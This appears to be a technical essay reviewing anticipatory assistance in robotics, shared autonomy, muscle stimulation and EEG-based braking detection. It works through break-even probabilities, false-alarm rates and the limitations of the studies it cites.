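The threshold p* therefore changes with the situation. Horvitz points out that unwanted help is worse when the user is absorbed in something else, which raises p*. A large screen lowers p* because an unwanted window covers less of what the user is doing. Being in a hurry also lowers p* because the user loses more when help fails to come.

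Horvitz tried this in LookOut, a program that read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it couldn't work out the day, it showed the whole week, which was less helpful but less likely to be wrong. People wanted more time to read longer messages before accepting help, so LookOut waited longer to offer help with them.

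A robot that can ask before acting needs two thresholds. Suppose that fetching a tool unasked saves 5 seconds when the prediction is right and loses 10 when it is wrong, so p* is 10/15, or 67%. Asking first saves 3 seconds if the answer is yes and loses 1 second if it is no, so it beats waiting once p exceeds 1/4, or 25%. Compared with asking, acting outright saves 2 more seconds when right and loses 9 more when wrong, so it is the best choice only above 9/11, or 82%. With these invented times, the robot at the bench should ask after the operator's first movement and fetch the screwdriver after the second.

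### The smoothie robot

A 2016 experiment provides measured values for b and c. In *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, Huang and Mutlu had 24 people order fruit smoothies from a robot arm while wearing eye-tracking glasses. For each smoothie, participants chose five fruits from a menu of 12 and asked for them one at a time. Each person ordered one smoothie while the arm predicted their choices and another while it waited for each request.

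The system got 55.83% of 120 predictions right, compared with 8 to 12.5% for guessing and 76% for the classifier on recorded data. In 8 of the 53 failures, the person hadn't looked at any fruit on the menu before speaking, so the system had nothing to base a prediction on. In another 18, the glasses registered glances at other fruits but not at the one the person ordered. When the glasses did register a glance at the right fruit, accuracy was 77.5%.

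| | Machine response time | Time from request to grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Without anticipation | 483 ms | 8.80 s |
| With anticipation, prediction right | 51 ms | 5.40 s |
| With anticipation, prediction wrong | 516 ms | 7.41 s |
| With anticipation, all requests | 256 ms | 6.29 s |

For machine response time, a correct prediction saves 483 − 51 = 432 ms (b), and a wrong one adds 516 − 483 = 33 ms (c). Acting on a prediction therefore saves time on average if its probability of being right is above 33/465, or about 7%. With 55.83% of predictions right, the mean saving is 0.5583 × 432 − 0.4417 × 33, or about 227 ms.

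The break-even probability of 7% is below the 8.3% chance of picking the right one of 12 fruits at random, so a robot that guessed blindly would not have lost time, provided its mistakes caused no more delay than these did. The 7% estimate is rough because response times varied widely, with standard deviations above 500 ms both without anticipation and after wrong predictions. If the trials are treated as independent, c could plausibly be as high as 200 ms, which would raise p* to about 32%, still well below the system's accuracy.

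Acting on even a wrong prediction led to a grasp 1.4 seconds sooner, on average, than waiting. By this measure, c is negative, so there is no break-even point. Huang and Mutlu explain that in 78% of cases the system had picked either the right fruit or one next to it, so the arm was already close when the person spoke. The remaining cases still averaged 8.06 seconds, perhaps because reaching toward any of the fruits covers part of the distance to the others.

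The arm acted on predictions in stages. About 30 times a second, the classifier identified the most likely fruit and gave a confidence score. The planner combined the last 15 results, covering about half a second, and gave each result a quarter less weight than the one after it, so that one stray glance had less influence. When the combined confidence reached 0.36, the planner plotted a path to the fruit. At 0.43, the arm began to move along part of the path, and it went further as confidence rose. Huang and Mutlu took both thresholds from their earlier work, in which a prediction above 0.36 could be correct and one above 0.43 was unlikely to be incorrect. The classifier's scores aren't necessarily calibrated probabilities, so it means little that both thresholds are much higher than 7%.

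Huang and Mutlu's robot arm did not close its gripper until the person had asked for a fruit, however high its confidence in the prediction. If the request matched the prediction, the arm finished the movement; otherwise, it stopped and planned a new path. They delayed the grasp so that the arm would have nothing to put back if the prediction was wrong.

Anticipation has some drawbacks that the timings don't measure. Eight participants said they preferred the robot that anticipated because it seemed more efficient, while two preferred the robot that waited. One of those two found it "freaky" that the anticipating robot could almost guess what they wanted, and the other disliked seeing it set off in the wrong direction. A third participant said the arm went for whatever they were looking at "before I even made a decision", so the arm may have influenced some of the choices it predicted.

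### When an action cannot be undone

Suppose the robot had gone further before the request. The first row of this table uses the measured response times, and the other two rows use invented times.

| What the robot does before the request | b | c | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans a path and starts to move | 0.43 s | 0.03 s | 7% |
| Also grasps the fruit | 4 s | 6 s, to put it back | 60% |
| Also drops it into the blender | 5 s | 60 s, to start the smoothie again | 92% |

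At 55.83% accuracy, grasping early would save time on most requests but lose about 0.4 seconds per request on average. Raising the accuracy to 80% would justify grasping early, but not acting early with the blender.

As c grows, p* approaches 100%. When an action is both harmful and permanent, such as injecting the wrong drug, hardly any prediction is reliable enough to act on. The designer can still save time by having the machine start the reversible steps early. A robot might fetch the syringe but wait for an order before injecting. This works best when the reversible steps take most of the time, as they did for an arm that had to travel to the fruit.

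### Rare events

Some of the events that most need a fast response are rare, which makes p very small. In a hypothetical example, a car's computer checks each one-second window of driving for signs that the driver is about to make an emergency stop. One window in 10,000 precedes such a stop. The detector catches 91% of these windows and gives a false alarm in 5% of the others.

A million windows contain 100 emergencies, and the detector catches 91. The other 999,900 windows produce 49,995 false alarms. Only 91 of the 50,086 alarms, about 0.2%, are correct. The driver would get a false alarm every 20 seconds and a correct one every three hours.

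The same detector looks excellent in an experiment with equal numbers of emergencies and ordinary windows, where 91 of every 96 alarms would be correct. A balanced sample can also distort training. Horvitz first trained LookOut on about 500 messages that called for a calendar and 500 that didn't, but few inboxes have that mix. A classifier trained this way will overestimate the probability of the rarer case unless its designers correct for the difference.

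When p is 0.2%, acting reduces delay or harm on average only if b is at least 550 times c. Automatic hard braking would be unlikely to meet that threshold, because a needless emergency stop can cause a crash. Building pressure in the brakes so they respond sooner might meet it, if the driver doesn't notice and the brakes hardly wear.

Catching all 100 emergencies would barely raise the share of alarms that are right above 0.2%, because false alarms far outnumber emergencies. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could give no more than about one false alarm per 11,000 ordinary windows. If the car acted only when a second signal with the same error rates also raised an alarm, and the two signals' errors were independent, about 3% of these joint alarms would be right, but the system would catch only 83% of emergencies. In practice, two signals from the same driver will often be wrong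 at the same time.

### Blending two sets of commands

When the operator and the robot steer the same arm or wheelchair, the robot can adjust its commitment continuously. The most common method is linear blending:

a = (1 − β)a_h + βa_r

Here a_h is the operator's command, a_r is the robot's own command toward the goal it has inferred, and a is the command the motors carry out. The weight β runs from 0, where the operator has full control, to 1, where the robot does. If β is 0.3, and the operator commands 10 cm per second forward while the robot commands 10 cm per second left, the arm moves forward at 7 cm per second and left at 3.

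Most designers make β depend on the robot's confidence in the predicted goal. In one well-known version, confidence is 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the nearest target and D is a cut-off beyond which confidence is zero. With a cut-off of 20 cm, a hand 5 cm from a cup gives a confidence of 0.75, and a hand 30 cm away gets no help.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, showed that the average of two safe paths can be unsafe. If a wheelchair user steers left around a pedestrian and the chair's computer steers right, blending the two commands with equal weights sends the chair straight at the pedestrian. Trautman proved that linear blending is a special case of a method in which the machine looks for the path that is jointly most probable given the operator's wishes, its own plan and the movements of other people. Linear blending assumes that the robot's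 options cluster around a single best path, which is false when the robot can pass an obstacle on either side.

Blending also fails when the operator's and the robot's commands point in opposite directions. At β = 0.5, equal and opposite commands cancel out and the arm stops.

### Helping with every possible goal at once

Another weakness of blending is that the robot usually has to settle on one goal before it helps. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, call this "predict-then-act". They tested it on an assistive arm that people steered with a joystick to spear one of three bites of food. On average, the robot took 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to help, and it helped for only 31% of the time. By the time it started helping, people had already done the hardest part, turning the fork to point downward.

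Every bite required the fork to point downward, so the robot could have turned it without knowing which bite the person wanted. The alternative method makes use of this. At each moment, the robot chooses the action a that minimises

Σ_g p(g) Q_g(x, u, a)

where p(g) is the probability of goal g, x is the current position, u is the person's command, and Q_g is the total cost still to come if g is the real goal. Suppose two bites are equally likely. Moving toward the left one saves 2 seconds if the person wants it and wastes 2 if not, which averages out at nothing. Turning the fork downward saves 3 seconds either way, so the robot does that first.

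An exact solution would be too slow to compute, because the robot would have to consider everything it might learn later. Javdani and colleagues use a shortcut called hindsight optimization, which assumes that the robot will know the goal after its next step. This allows 50 updates a second. The drawback is that the robot never moves just to find out what the person wants, but it rarely needs to, because the person keeps giving commands. The method infers goals only from those commands. If it also used the arm's movements, the robot would treat its own actions as evidence and become ever more certain of its first guess.

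*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) had already found that helping toward all goals saved people time and joystick movement, but that opinions of the method were mixed. According to the later paper, ten people picked up objects with this method and with blending. They were faster with this method but felt less in control, and one disliked feeling that the robot had "a mind of its own". On average, they slightly preferred blending.

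In the harder feeding task, the preference reversed. The 22 participants ranked the all-goals method above blending and were faster with it than with blending or the joystick alone. Blending was no faster than the joystick alone. A fully autonomous arm was the fastest, but it chose the bite itself, and one user complained that it ignored the marshmallow they wanted. With the all-goals method, if the camera had misjudged the position of a bite, the arm kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the person tried to correct it.

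In a third experiment, a robot stamped boxes while a person tied ribbons around them, and the robot had to avoid the box the person was working on. Planning over all goals reduced the time people spent waiting and the time their hands were too close to the robot's. It didn't clearly shorten the whole task, because the predict-then-act robot could use a better motion planner once it had chosen a box.

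Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*. They argue mathematically that the best level of assistance falls as uncertainty about the goal rises, and increases when obstacles leave less room for error. Their system learns to set the blending weight from the probabilities of all the goals, and they report that when uncertainty was high, it finished tasks 23% faster than methods that infer the goal first and set the weight separately. But their proof relies on assistance becoming more valuable as the goal becomes clearer, which is true when different goals require different movements. With the fork, all the goals began with the same movement, so uncertainty about the goal was no reason to wait.

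### Assistron and SAPS

Two systems from 2026 combine an operator's commands with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Both use a ready-made model called π0.5. Vision-language-action models can attempt many household tasks, but they often fail at the moment of contact or when objects aren't where they usually are.

*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between user and robot according to where mistakes are serious. The user says what to do, and the robot makes the long movements alone. When its wrist camera shows that it is close to an object and the model is about to open or close the gripper, the robot hands control to the user's joystick. An error on the way to a cup delays the task by a second or two, but opening the gripper too early can drop the pen that was meant to go into the cup. The user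 can also take over at any time.

While the user is steering, Assistron combines the user's command with the vision-language-action model's predictions of which movements would make sense in the scene. To do this, it extends the Bayesian method that Song and colleagues developed for navigation. If the model predicts that both left and right would make sense and the user pushes left, the result is a sensible movement to the left instead of an average of the two commands. When participants put a grape in a drawer, this method produced shorter paths than linear blending.

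In the main test, 17 novices tidied a table in five steps, such as opening a drawer and putting a pen in a cup. They took an average of 324.5 seconds with Assistron and 305.9 with the joystick alone, so Assistron saved no time. But they spent only about 183 seconds steering or speaking with Assistron (56.5% of the time), 40% less than with the joystick. They found Assistron less demanding mentally and physically, but trusted it less. They completed 91.3% of the steps with Assistron and 96.3% with the joystick, while the model on its own completed 13.7%.

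In the Assistron study, people who were slow with the joystick also saved the most time. The correlation was strong (0.76), but some of it would appear even if the system helped everyone equally, because anyone who happened to have a bad run with the joystick would seem to improve afterwards.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS* (not the Zhou who recorded gaze in *Gaze Prompts*), use a simpler approach. The robot carries out the model's commands whenever the user leaves the controls alone, which is close to "act unless vetoed". When the user does steer, one of three rules sets the robot's weight. Under the takeover rule, the weight drops to 0. Under equal blending, it is 0.5. Under the agreement rule, it depends on the angle θ between the two commands:

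β = 1 / (1 + exp(−6 cos θ))

| | Takeover | Equal blending | Agreement rule | Manual control only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's weight, same direction | 0 | 0.5 | 0.998 | – |
| Robot's weight, right angles | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Robot's weight, opposite directions | 0 | 0.5 | 0.002 | – |
| Success in simulation, 14 people | 65.5% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 44.0% |
| Success with a real arm, 13 people | 77.4% | 64.3% | 67.2% | 34.5% |

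Without human help, the model succeeded 8.3% of the time in both settings. Equal blending did no better than manual control in simulation, probably because one task required the user to push against the model for a long time, and the two commands cancelled out. The agreement rule avoids this because the robot gives way almost completely when the user pushes in the opposite direction. When the two commands are at right angles, however, the rule averages them equally, just as equal blending does. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this can steer the arm into an obstacle when the model steers toward one side of it and the user toward the other.

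With the real arm, successful attempts took 34 to 38 seconds with SAPS and 42 seconds with manual control. With SAPS, users steered for less than half the time. But a man with quadriplegia who was very experienced with robot arms preferred manual control. He found it less work than any of the three rules on the real arm, even though SAPS made him about 15% faster.

Both studies show that an operator can compensate for a model that often fails by itself, provided the robot yields at the right moments. They offer little evidence about how well a machine can predict its operator's goal, because Assistron's users stated the goal aloud and SAPS does not try to infer one.

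### Timing a spoken warning

An operator may need to act before a spoken suggestion ends. *Timing the Message* (Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each word takes about 0.3 seconds. "Slow down" then takes 0.6 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 18 metres. "Slow down to avoid the left merging vehicle" takes 2.4 seconds, or 72 metres. The longer message puts the instruction first, so the driver can start braking after the second word and hear the reason while slowing down. A driver who hears only "Slow down" and doesn't know the reason may brake too hard and get hit from behind.

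Hsu and colleagues trained a program to decide when to speak, what to say and how long the message should be. It learned by trial and error with simulated people, who needed time to understand each message and more time to react. In a game about landing a spacecraft, a version that assumed instant understanding and reaction succeeded in 22% of attempts. Accounting for the time it takes to speak raised this to 94%, and adding the reaction delay raised it to 97%. In a motorway merging task, the figures were 28%, 87% and 93%. The gains from adding the reaction delay were small enough to be chance, so most of the benefit came from allowing for the length of the message.

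In a harder version of the landing game, the full program gave short warnings while the spacecraft was in danger, then switched to longer, more informative messages once the descent had slowed.

All the people in these tests were simulated, and a language model estimated the word at which a listener would understand each message. The simulated people always had a delay, so a program that ignored delays was bound to do badly. The results also depended heavily on the length of the delay. Programs trained on reactions of around two time steps, or roughly 0.6 seconds, succeeded in at least 96% of landings when the simulated pilot reacted that fast or faster. They failed every time when the pilot took three steps, and even a program trained for three steps succeeded in only 11% of attempts. The extra step is roughly 0.3 seconds, and reaction times can easily vary that much between real drivers,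 or in the same driver between being rested and being tired.

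## Speeding up the operator's own movement

Anticipatory assistance can also act on the operator's body, by making a muscle contract sooner or strengthening a movement that has just begun. A wrong prediction then makes the operator do something they didn't intend, which is worse than a robot arm setting off in the wrong direction. A device saves more time if it acts before the person shows any sign of moving, but it avoids most of these mistakes if it waits until it detects muscle activity from a movement they have started.

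### Preemptive Action

Electrical muscle stimulation makes a muscle contract by sending a current through electrodes on the skin above it. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) used it to make people tap a touch screen sooner. Twelve people tapped with their ring finger as soon as a target appeared. The device fired at a random moment between 200 ms before the target and 400 ms after it. After each tap, participants rated their sense of agency from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

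When the device fired at the same moment as the target appeared, the finger tapped after about 48 ms, far faster than anyone can react, and the average rating was 1.25. When it fired about 300 ms after the target, the average rating was 6.81, but the device saved no time. Kasahara and colleagues fitted a curve to the ratings in between:

A = 1 / (1 + exp(0.017(G − 77.6)))

Here G is the time gained in milliseconds and A is the sense of agency, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The curve gives an agency of 0.79 for no gain, 0.49 for a gain of 80 ms and 0.20 for 160 ms. The researchers chose 80 ms as the best compromise. Agency has fallen to about the middle of the scale at that point, so the phrase "without compromising agency" in the paper's subtitle is an overstatement.

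The finger taps about 40 ms after the stimulation, so to gain 80 ms for someone who normally takes 280 ms, the device should fire 280 − 80 − 40 = 160 ms after the target appears. In a second experiment, the device fired at 160 ms for all 12 new participants, although their unaided reaction times ranged from 180 to 350 ms, with an average of 229 ms. By the same formula, the average gain would be 29 ms. The slowest person would gain 150 ms and lose most of their sense of agency, while the fastest would tap before the stimulation took effect.

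To test whether intent made a difference, the second experiment also included a condition in which participants relaxed and let the device move the finger. Their average agency rating was 1.1, significantly lower than when they were trying to tap. The taps were not significantly faster when people tried, so the device was evidently producing the tap either way. In the first experiment, one participant said that when they gave the top agency rating, they had not noticed the device moving them.

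Preemptive Action assumes that the person will tap, rather than inferring their intent. The assumption held in the experiment because tapping was the participants' only task. Kasahara and colleagues deliberately left out any choice, because people who have one may later believe that they chose whatever the device made them do.

### Myo-Action

The device in *Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) acts only after the person starts. Electrodes over the forearm muscle that bends the fingers detect its electrical activity, and the device then stimulates that muscle for 40 ms.

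Electrical stimulation can speed up a movement that has already begun. A muscle becomes electrically active before it produces any force, because the contraction takes time to develop and the tendon has to tighten. Stimulation shortens this delay by activating small, slow muscle fibres and large, fast ones at once, whereas in a voluntary contraction the nervous system recruits the small fibres first and adds the large ones as more force is needed. Tanaka and colleagues cite measured delays of 22.8 ms in voluntary contractions and 9.7 ms in stimulated ones. Their device takes only about 0.3 ms to detect the electrical activity and switch on the current, so the stimulated contraction can produce force before the voluntary one does.

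In the first test, 12 people pressed a sensor whenever a green light came on. The sensor registered a press only when the force reached that of a normal keystroke. The participants' average reaction time fell from 198.6 ms without stimulation to 175.3 ms with it. This 23 ms gain is larger than the 13 ms difference between the two delays, probably because the force also builds up faster.

In the second test, half the lights were green, meaning "press", and half were red, meaning "do not press". Tanaka and colleagues compared Myo-Action with a device that fired at a preset time, as in Preemptive Action, whatever the colour of the light.

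| | Myo-Action | Preset stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 89.2% | 50.4% |
| Sense of agency, green light (1 to 7) | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Sense of agency, red light (1 to 7) | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Reaction time, green light | 242 ms | 232 ms |

If a device makes people press every time, they will be right on half the trials. The participants' 50.4% accuracy therefore means that they could almost never resist the preset stimulation. Some gave up trying, and one said, "I just stopped paying attention."

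Most of Myo-Action's errors came from stimulating the muscle when people had not intended to press. One possible reason is that people who see a red light may tense the finger slightly and then stop. This would not cause a press without the device, but stimulation triggered by the first trace of muscle activity could complete the movement. Waiting for stronger activity would prevent some of these errors but lose some of the 23 ms gained.

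The gain was also smaller when people had to decide. They took 258 ms in practice trials without stimulation, 16 ms longer than with Myo-Action. The practice trials always came first, so practice may explain some of this difference.

Myo-Action gains no lead time from predicting the operator's choice, so it also works when that choice is unpredictable. Tanaka and colleagues have tested only simple movements, and a throw or a step would require stimulating several muscles in the right order.

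### Priming the brain

A third method leaves the movement entirely to the person. In *Primed Action*, Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025) held a magnetic coil over the part of the brain that controls movement and delivered a single pulse when a beep and a white screen told the participant to press a key. The pulse was about 80% of the minimum strength needed to make a muscle respond. It was meant to make the brain cells easier to activate, so that the person's own command would form sooner.

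Among 12 people, the sense of agency was much higher with Primed Action than with muscle stimulation, and not significantly different from when the coil was over a brain area unrelated to movement. The time saving is less certain, because the main statistical test found no significant effect on reaction time (p = 0.097). The 8 ms saving that Primed Action is known for comes from an additional analysis that accounted for variation between trials.

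The pulse must also arrive with the signal, so the device needs the timing of the event in advance, but it doesn't need a prediction of what the person will do. Primed Action can't force a movement, so it should work when people have a choice, but Tanaka and colleagues tested only the simple key press.

The three devices' agency ratings aren't directly comparable because people judge each condition against the others in the same session. Muscle stimulation feels worse next to a method that never moves the finger.

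| | Preemptive Action | Myo-Action | Primed Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | at a preset time after the signal | when the muscle becomes active | together with the signal |
| Time gained | 80 ms for someone who takes 280 ms | 23 ms, or about 16 ms with a choice | about 8 ms, uncertain |
| If the person decides not to move | moves them anyway | usually does nothing | can't move them |

A stimulator could in principle use brain signals to detect that someone is about to move before the muscle becomes active. *Myo Action* mentions an experiment that tried this with EEG. People kept more of their sense of agency, but the researchers didn't report reaction times, and their system had error rates of up to about 30%. Car researchers have studied the trade-off between speed and certainty in more detail.

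### Brake assist

A driver who sees a hazard has to lift one foot from the accelerator, move it to the brake and press. Brake assist, a common feature in modern cars, helps with the last step. It measures how fast the pedal goes down. Drivers slowing for a junction usually press gradually, while drivers trying to avoid a collision stamp on the pedal. If the pedal moves fast enough, the system infers an emergency and applies the brakes fully, even if the driver isn't pressing hard enough to do so. It reduces the braking when the driver eases off the pedal.

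Like Myo-Action, brake assist activates only after the person has started to act. It can shorten the car's braking distance, but not the driver's reaction time. Braking distance is v²/2a, where v is the car's speed and a its deceleration. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, a hesitant driver who brakes at 6 m/s² needs 64 metres to stop. Full braking at 9 m/s² takes 43 metres, so the system would shorten this driver's braking distance by 21 metres. It wouldn't help a driver who already brakes fully.

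These distances are calculated, and the benefit on real roads depends on how many drivers brake too gently. That benefit is hard to isolate in crash statistics because cars with brake assist are often newer and have other safety systems. Acting on the system's inference is still fairly safe because the driver is already braking, so a false alarm makes the stop harder than intended rather than starting an unwanted one.

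### Detecting the intent to brake

After a hazard appears, a car can take about a second to slow noticeably, even when the driver decides to brake several hundred milliseconds before that. Stefan Haufe and colleagues in Berlin tried to use the time between the decision and the slowing in a 2011 experiment, described in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016). Eighteen people in a driving simulator followed 20 metres behind a car at 100 km/h. Every 20 to 40 seconds, the car in front braked sharply and the driver had to do the same. The team recorded brain activity from 64 scalp electrodes, muscle activity in the right leg, and pedal movements.

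A program trained to distinguish these emergencies from ordinary driving detected them about 130 ms earlier with brain and muscle signals than with data from the pedals and the car alone. Most of the gain came from the brain signals. Drivers took 660 ms on average to react, according to Scientific American's *Fast Brake*, so the gain was about a fifth of their reaction time.

At 100 km/h, a car travels about 3.6 metres in 130 ms. A car braking at 9 m/s² is still moving at 29 km/h 3.6 metres before it stops. Braking 130 ms earlier could therefore turn a collision at 29 km/h into a near miss.

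Haufe explained in *Put the brakes on using your brain power* (2011) that the 130 ms is an average over all possible detection thresholds. Some would be far too sensitive for a real car, so the average doesn't show how much time would remain at a threshold strict enough for the road.

It is also debatable how much of what the program detected was intent. Blankertz and colleagues describe three overlapping brain responses. The visual areas respond to the brake lights, a later wave reflects the driver's recognition that the lights matter, and then the readiness potential appears as the leg prepares to move. Only the readiness potential relates directly to the coming action, while the other two show that the driver has noticed something important.

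Liang, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested both emergency and ordinary braking in *EEG-based emergency braking intention detection during simulated driving*. Ten people made emergency stops when the car in front braked, and at other times slowed down whenever they liked. The best program detected emergency braking quite well 200 ms before the driver pressed the pedal (an F1 score of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1), but it could hardly distinguish ordinary braking from driving without braking (0.17).

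Braking in response to brake lights and ordinary braking involve the same foot movement and the same intent to slow down. But ordinary braking had no external cue and lacked the brain response to an important event. This suggests that the program relied heavily on the driver's response to the brake lights. A better test of intent would include hazards that drivers notice but avoid by steering.

In a modern car, radar can detect that the car in front is braking before the driver's brain responds. The driver's brain signals would then be more useful as a second check on whether the situation is dangerous. Liang and colleagues mention a system by Bi and others that combined brain signals with information about the car's surroundings, which improved accuracy and reduced false alarms.

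### False alarms

Science News reported that Haufe and colleagues' system, at its best setting, would have braked wrongly almost twice an hour. Real emergencies came about 120 times an hour in the experiment, so the system would have been right nearly every time it braked. But someone who drives an hour a day and needs one emergency stop a year would get about 700 needless stops a year. The neuroscientist Raja Parasuraman, who was not involved in the study, told Science News that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% false alarm rate.

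Later studies report higher accuracy or earlier detection, but their figures need the same scrutiny. *Detection of Driver Braking Intention Using EEG Signals During Simulated Driving* (Nguyen and Chung, 2019) reports detecting emergency braking about 600 ms before the driver pressed the pedal, with 91% accuracy. Ten people drove a simulated truck while pedestrians or animals suddenly crossed the road. The program examined brain activity in one-second windows, each starting an eighth of a second after the previous one.

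With that step size, the program misclassified 8.2% of the ordinary driving samples as intent to brake. At eight samples per second, this amounts to about 39 false detections a minute. Many would occur in clusters, because neighbouring samples share seven-eighths of their data. Requiring several detections in a row would remove some of them, but each extra sample would shorten the lead time by an eighth of a second.

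The overlap also inflates the 91%. Nguyen and Chung mixed all the samples before dividing them into training and validation sets. Two nearly identical samples from the same emergency could end up in different sets, so the program was partly tested on data it had already seen. Keeping each emergency entirely in one set would have prevented this.

Drivers took an average of 876 ms to brake, so a detection 600 ms before braking comes only about 276 ms after the pedestrian or animal appears. By then the driver may have seen the hazard but not yet decided what to do, so it is unclear whether the detection reflects an intention to brake.

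Liang and colleagues' program scored well on one measure and poorly on another. Its AUC for distinguishing emergency braking from ordinary driving was 0.94, 200 ms before the driver braked. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher score than a randomly chosen moment of ordinary driving. The program's F1, which unlike AUC is affected by how rare emergencies are, was only 0.65. If the number of missed emergencies equaled the number of false alarms, about a third of the program's alarms were false, and it missed about a third of the emergencies.

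A false alarm does less harm if the car responds with something milder than braking. Blankertz and colleagues suggest tightening the seat belts, which would protect the driver in a crash and cause only brief discomfort otherwise. They also warn that acting on brain signals can take away the driver's chance to change their mind. A driver who is about to brake may realise there is room to steer around the obstacle, and automatic braking could then interfere with that better manoeuvre.

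### From the simulator to the road

Simulators don't vibrate or turn like a real car, and the driver knows that nobody can get hurt. *Electrophysiology-based detection of emergency braking intention in real-world driving* (Haufe, Kim and colleagues, 2014) repeated the Berlin experiment with 20 people in a real car on a closed test track. The brain responses and the improvement from adding brain and muscle signals to the pedal data were similar to those in the simulator. The results also held when the drivers did a listening task that imitated a passenger talking.

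This answers the objection that the method works only in a simulator, but the emergencies were still unrealistic because the drivers knew the car ahead would brake repeatedly. On an ordinary road, drivers may go months without an emergency stop, and they may be looking at a phone when they need one.

Distraction can cancel out much of the 130 ms that Haufe and colleagues gained. In *Emergency Braking Evoked Brain Activities during Distracted Driving* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2022), 30 people braked for pedestrians in a simulator while doing other tasks. Matching arrows on the screen delayed braking by 107 ms, remembering spoken numbers by 67 ms, and mentally rotating arrows by 126 ms.

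Distraction also changed which parts of the brain were active during braking. A detector trained on attentive drivers might therefore work less well on distracted ones, who need the most help. The test-track result with the listening task is encouraging, but listening caused the shortest delay of the three distractions in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

Ordinary driving also involves many intentions besides emergency braking. *Mind2Drive* (2026), a paper on brain signals in on-road driving, notes that earlier studies focused on isolated events, such as a single braking manoeuvre. A car in traffic would have to interpret the driver's brain signals continuously, including during long periods when the driver intends nothing in particular.

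### A brain-computer interface with an AI copilot

A brain-computer interface turns brain activity into commands for a cursor or a robot arm, which can help people who can't use their hands. Recording that activity with EEG needs no surgery, but the resulting commands are noisy and slow to take effect. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at UCLA added an AI "copilot" that infers which target the person is heading for and helps them reach it. Four people took part, one of them a man paralysed from the waist down, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025).

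Participants moved the cursor by performing, or trying to perform, actions such as moving the left leg. A neural network recognised the pattern of brain activity, and a filter turned it into a smooth movement. To make sure the network wasn't just picking up eye movements, the team varied where each instruction appeared around the screen during training, so where people looked gave no reliable clue to the action. By contrast, the cap in Lyu and colleagues' experiment detected where people were looking.

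In the cursor task, participants had 24 seconds to reach one of eight targets and hold the cursor there for half a second. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review, reports that the paralysed participant's target hit rate was 3.9 times as high with the copilot as without it, and that the average for the others was 2.1 times as high. The copilot shared control of the cursor, much as in the blending methods used with joysticks, but the supplement to Lee and colleagues' paper doesn't give its share of the movement. The 3.9-fold increase therefore compares the man and the copilot together with the man alone, and doesn't mean that his brain signals became clearer.

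In the robot-arm task, a camera located blocks on a table and the crosses where the participant had to put them. The participant steered the arm horizontally. Once the arm came within 2.54 cm of the centre of a block or a cross, it picked up or put down the block by itself. Each block was 28 cm from the nearest cross, so on a direct path between them, the participant steered for about 91% of the horizontal distance. The machine covered the last 9% and did all the gripping, lowering and lifting.

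Help with that small part of the journey made a large difference. With a single block to move, the paralysed participant succeeded in 0 of 32 attempts without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it. The other three participants together succeeded in 25 of 80 attempts without it and 63 of 80 with it. Without the copilot, people often reached the block but failed to pick it up, or put it down in the wrong place.

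The copilot could predict which block the person wanted only from where they steered the arm. If they drifted too close to the wrong block, the arm picked that one up. In a longer task with four blocks, people could correct such mistakes. The paralysed participant took about six and a half minutes with the copilot and couldn't complete the task without it. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* gives his success rate as 93%. He did the task seven times, so 26 of the 28 blocks probably ended up in the right place.

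In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, bioengineer Eduardo Fernández pointed out that the study included only one patient and that its tasks were not designed to resemble everyday activities. The choice of patient also matters, since Lee and colleagues stopped testing two other people with paraplegia after a day because their brain activity changed too little when they tried to move their legs. Other actions or mental tasks might have worked for them, but the team did not look for any.

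## Testing whether a robot that anticipates makes the team faster

A robot that starts earlier doesn't necessarily get the job finished earlier. Huang and Mutlu's smoothie robot grasped fruit sooner when it anticipated requests, but they compared it only with the same robot waiting for each order. That comparison is reasonable in a study of how a robot should serve drinks, but on an assembly line, people would also want to know how long the job takes without the robot.

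### The person-alone condition

A fair test has the same people do the same job under three conditions: alone, with a robot that reacts, and with a robot that anticipates. The difference in time between the two robot conditions is the effect of anticipating. Comparing either one with working alone gives the effect of having the robot, which may well slow the work down.

Suppose a worker fits parts one after another. Each part takes 8 seconds to fit and 5 seconds to fetch from a shelf. A robot can fetch the parts instead, but it takes 14 seconds for each one. If the robot works on request, the worker also spends one second asking. If it anticipates, it sets off for the next part as soon as the worker starts fitting the current one. When it brings the wrong part, the worker has to ask for the right one and wait again.

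| | Calculation | Seconds per part |
|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 8 + 5 | 13 |
| Help on request | 8 + 1 + 14 | 23 |
| Anticipatory help, right part | 14 (the worker fits a part meanwhile) | 14 |
| Anticipatory help, wrong part | 14 + 1 + 14 | 29 |
| Anticipatory help, right 80% of the time | 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 29 | 17 |

A study with only the two robot conditions would correctly report that anticipation cut the time per part by 26%, from 23 seconds to 17, but it would not show that the worker is still faster without the robot.

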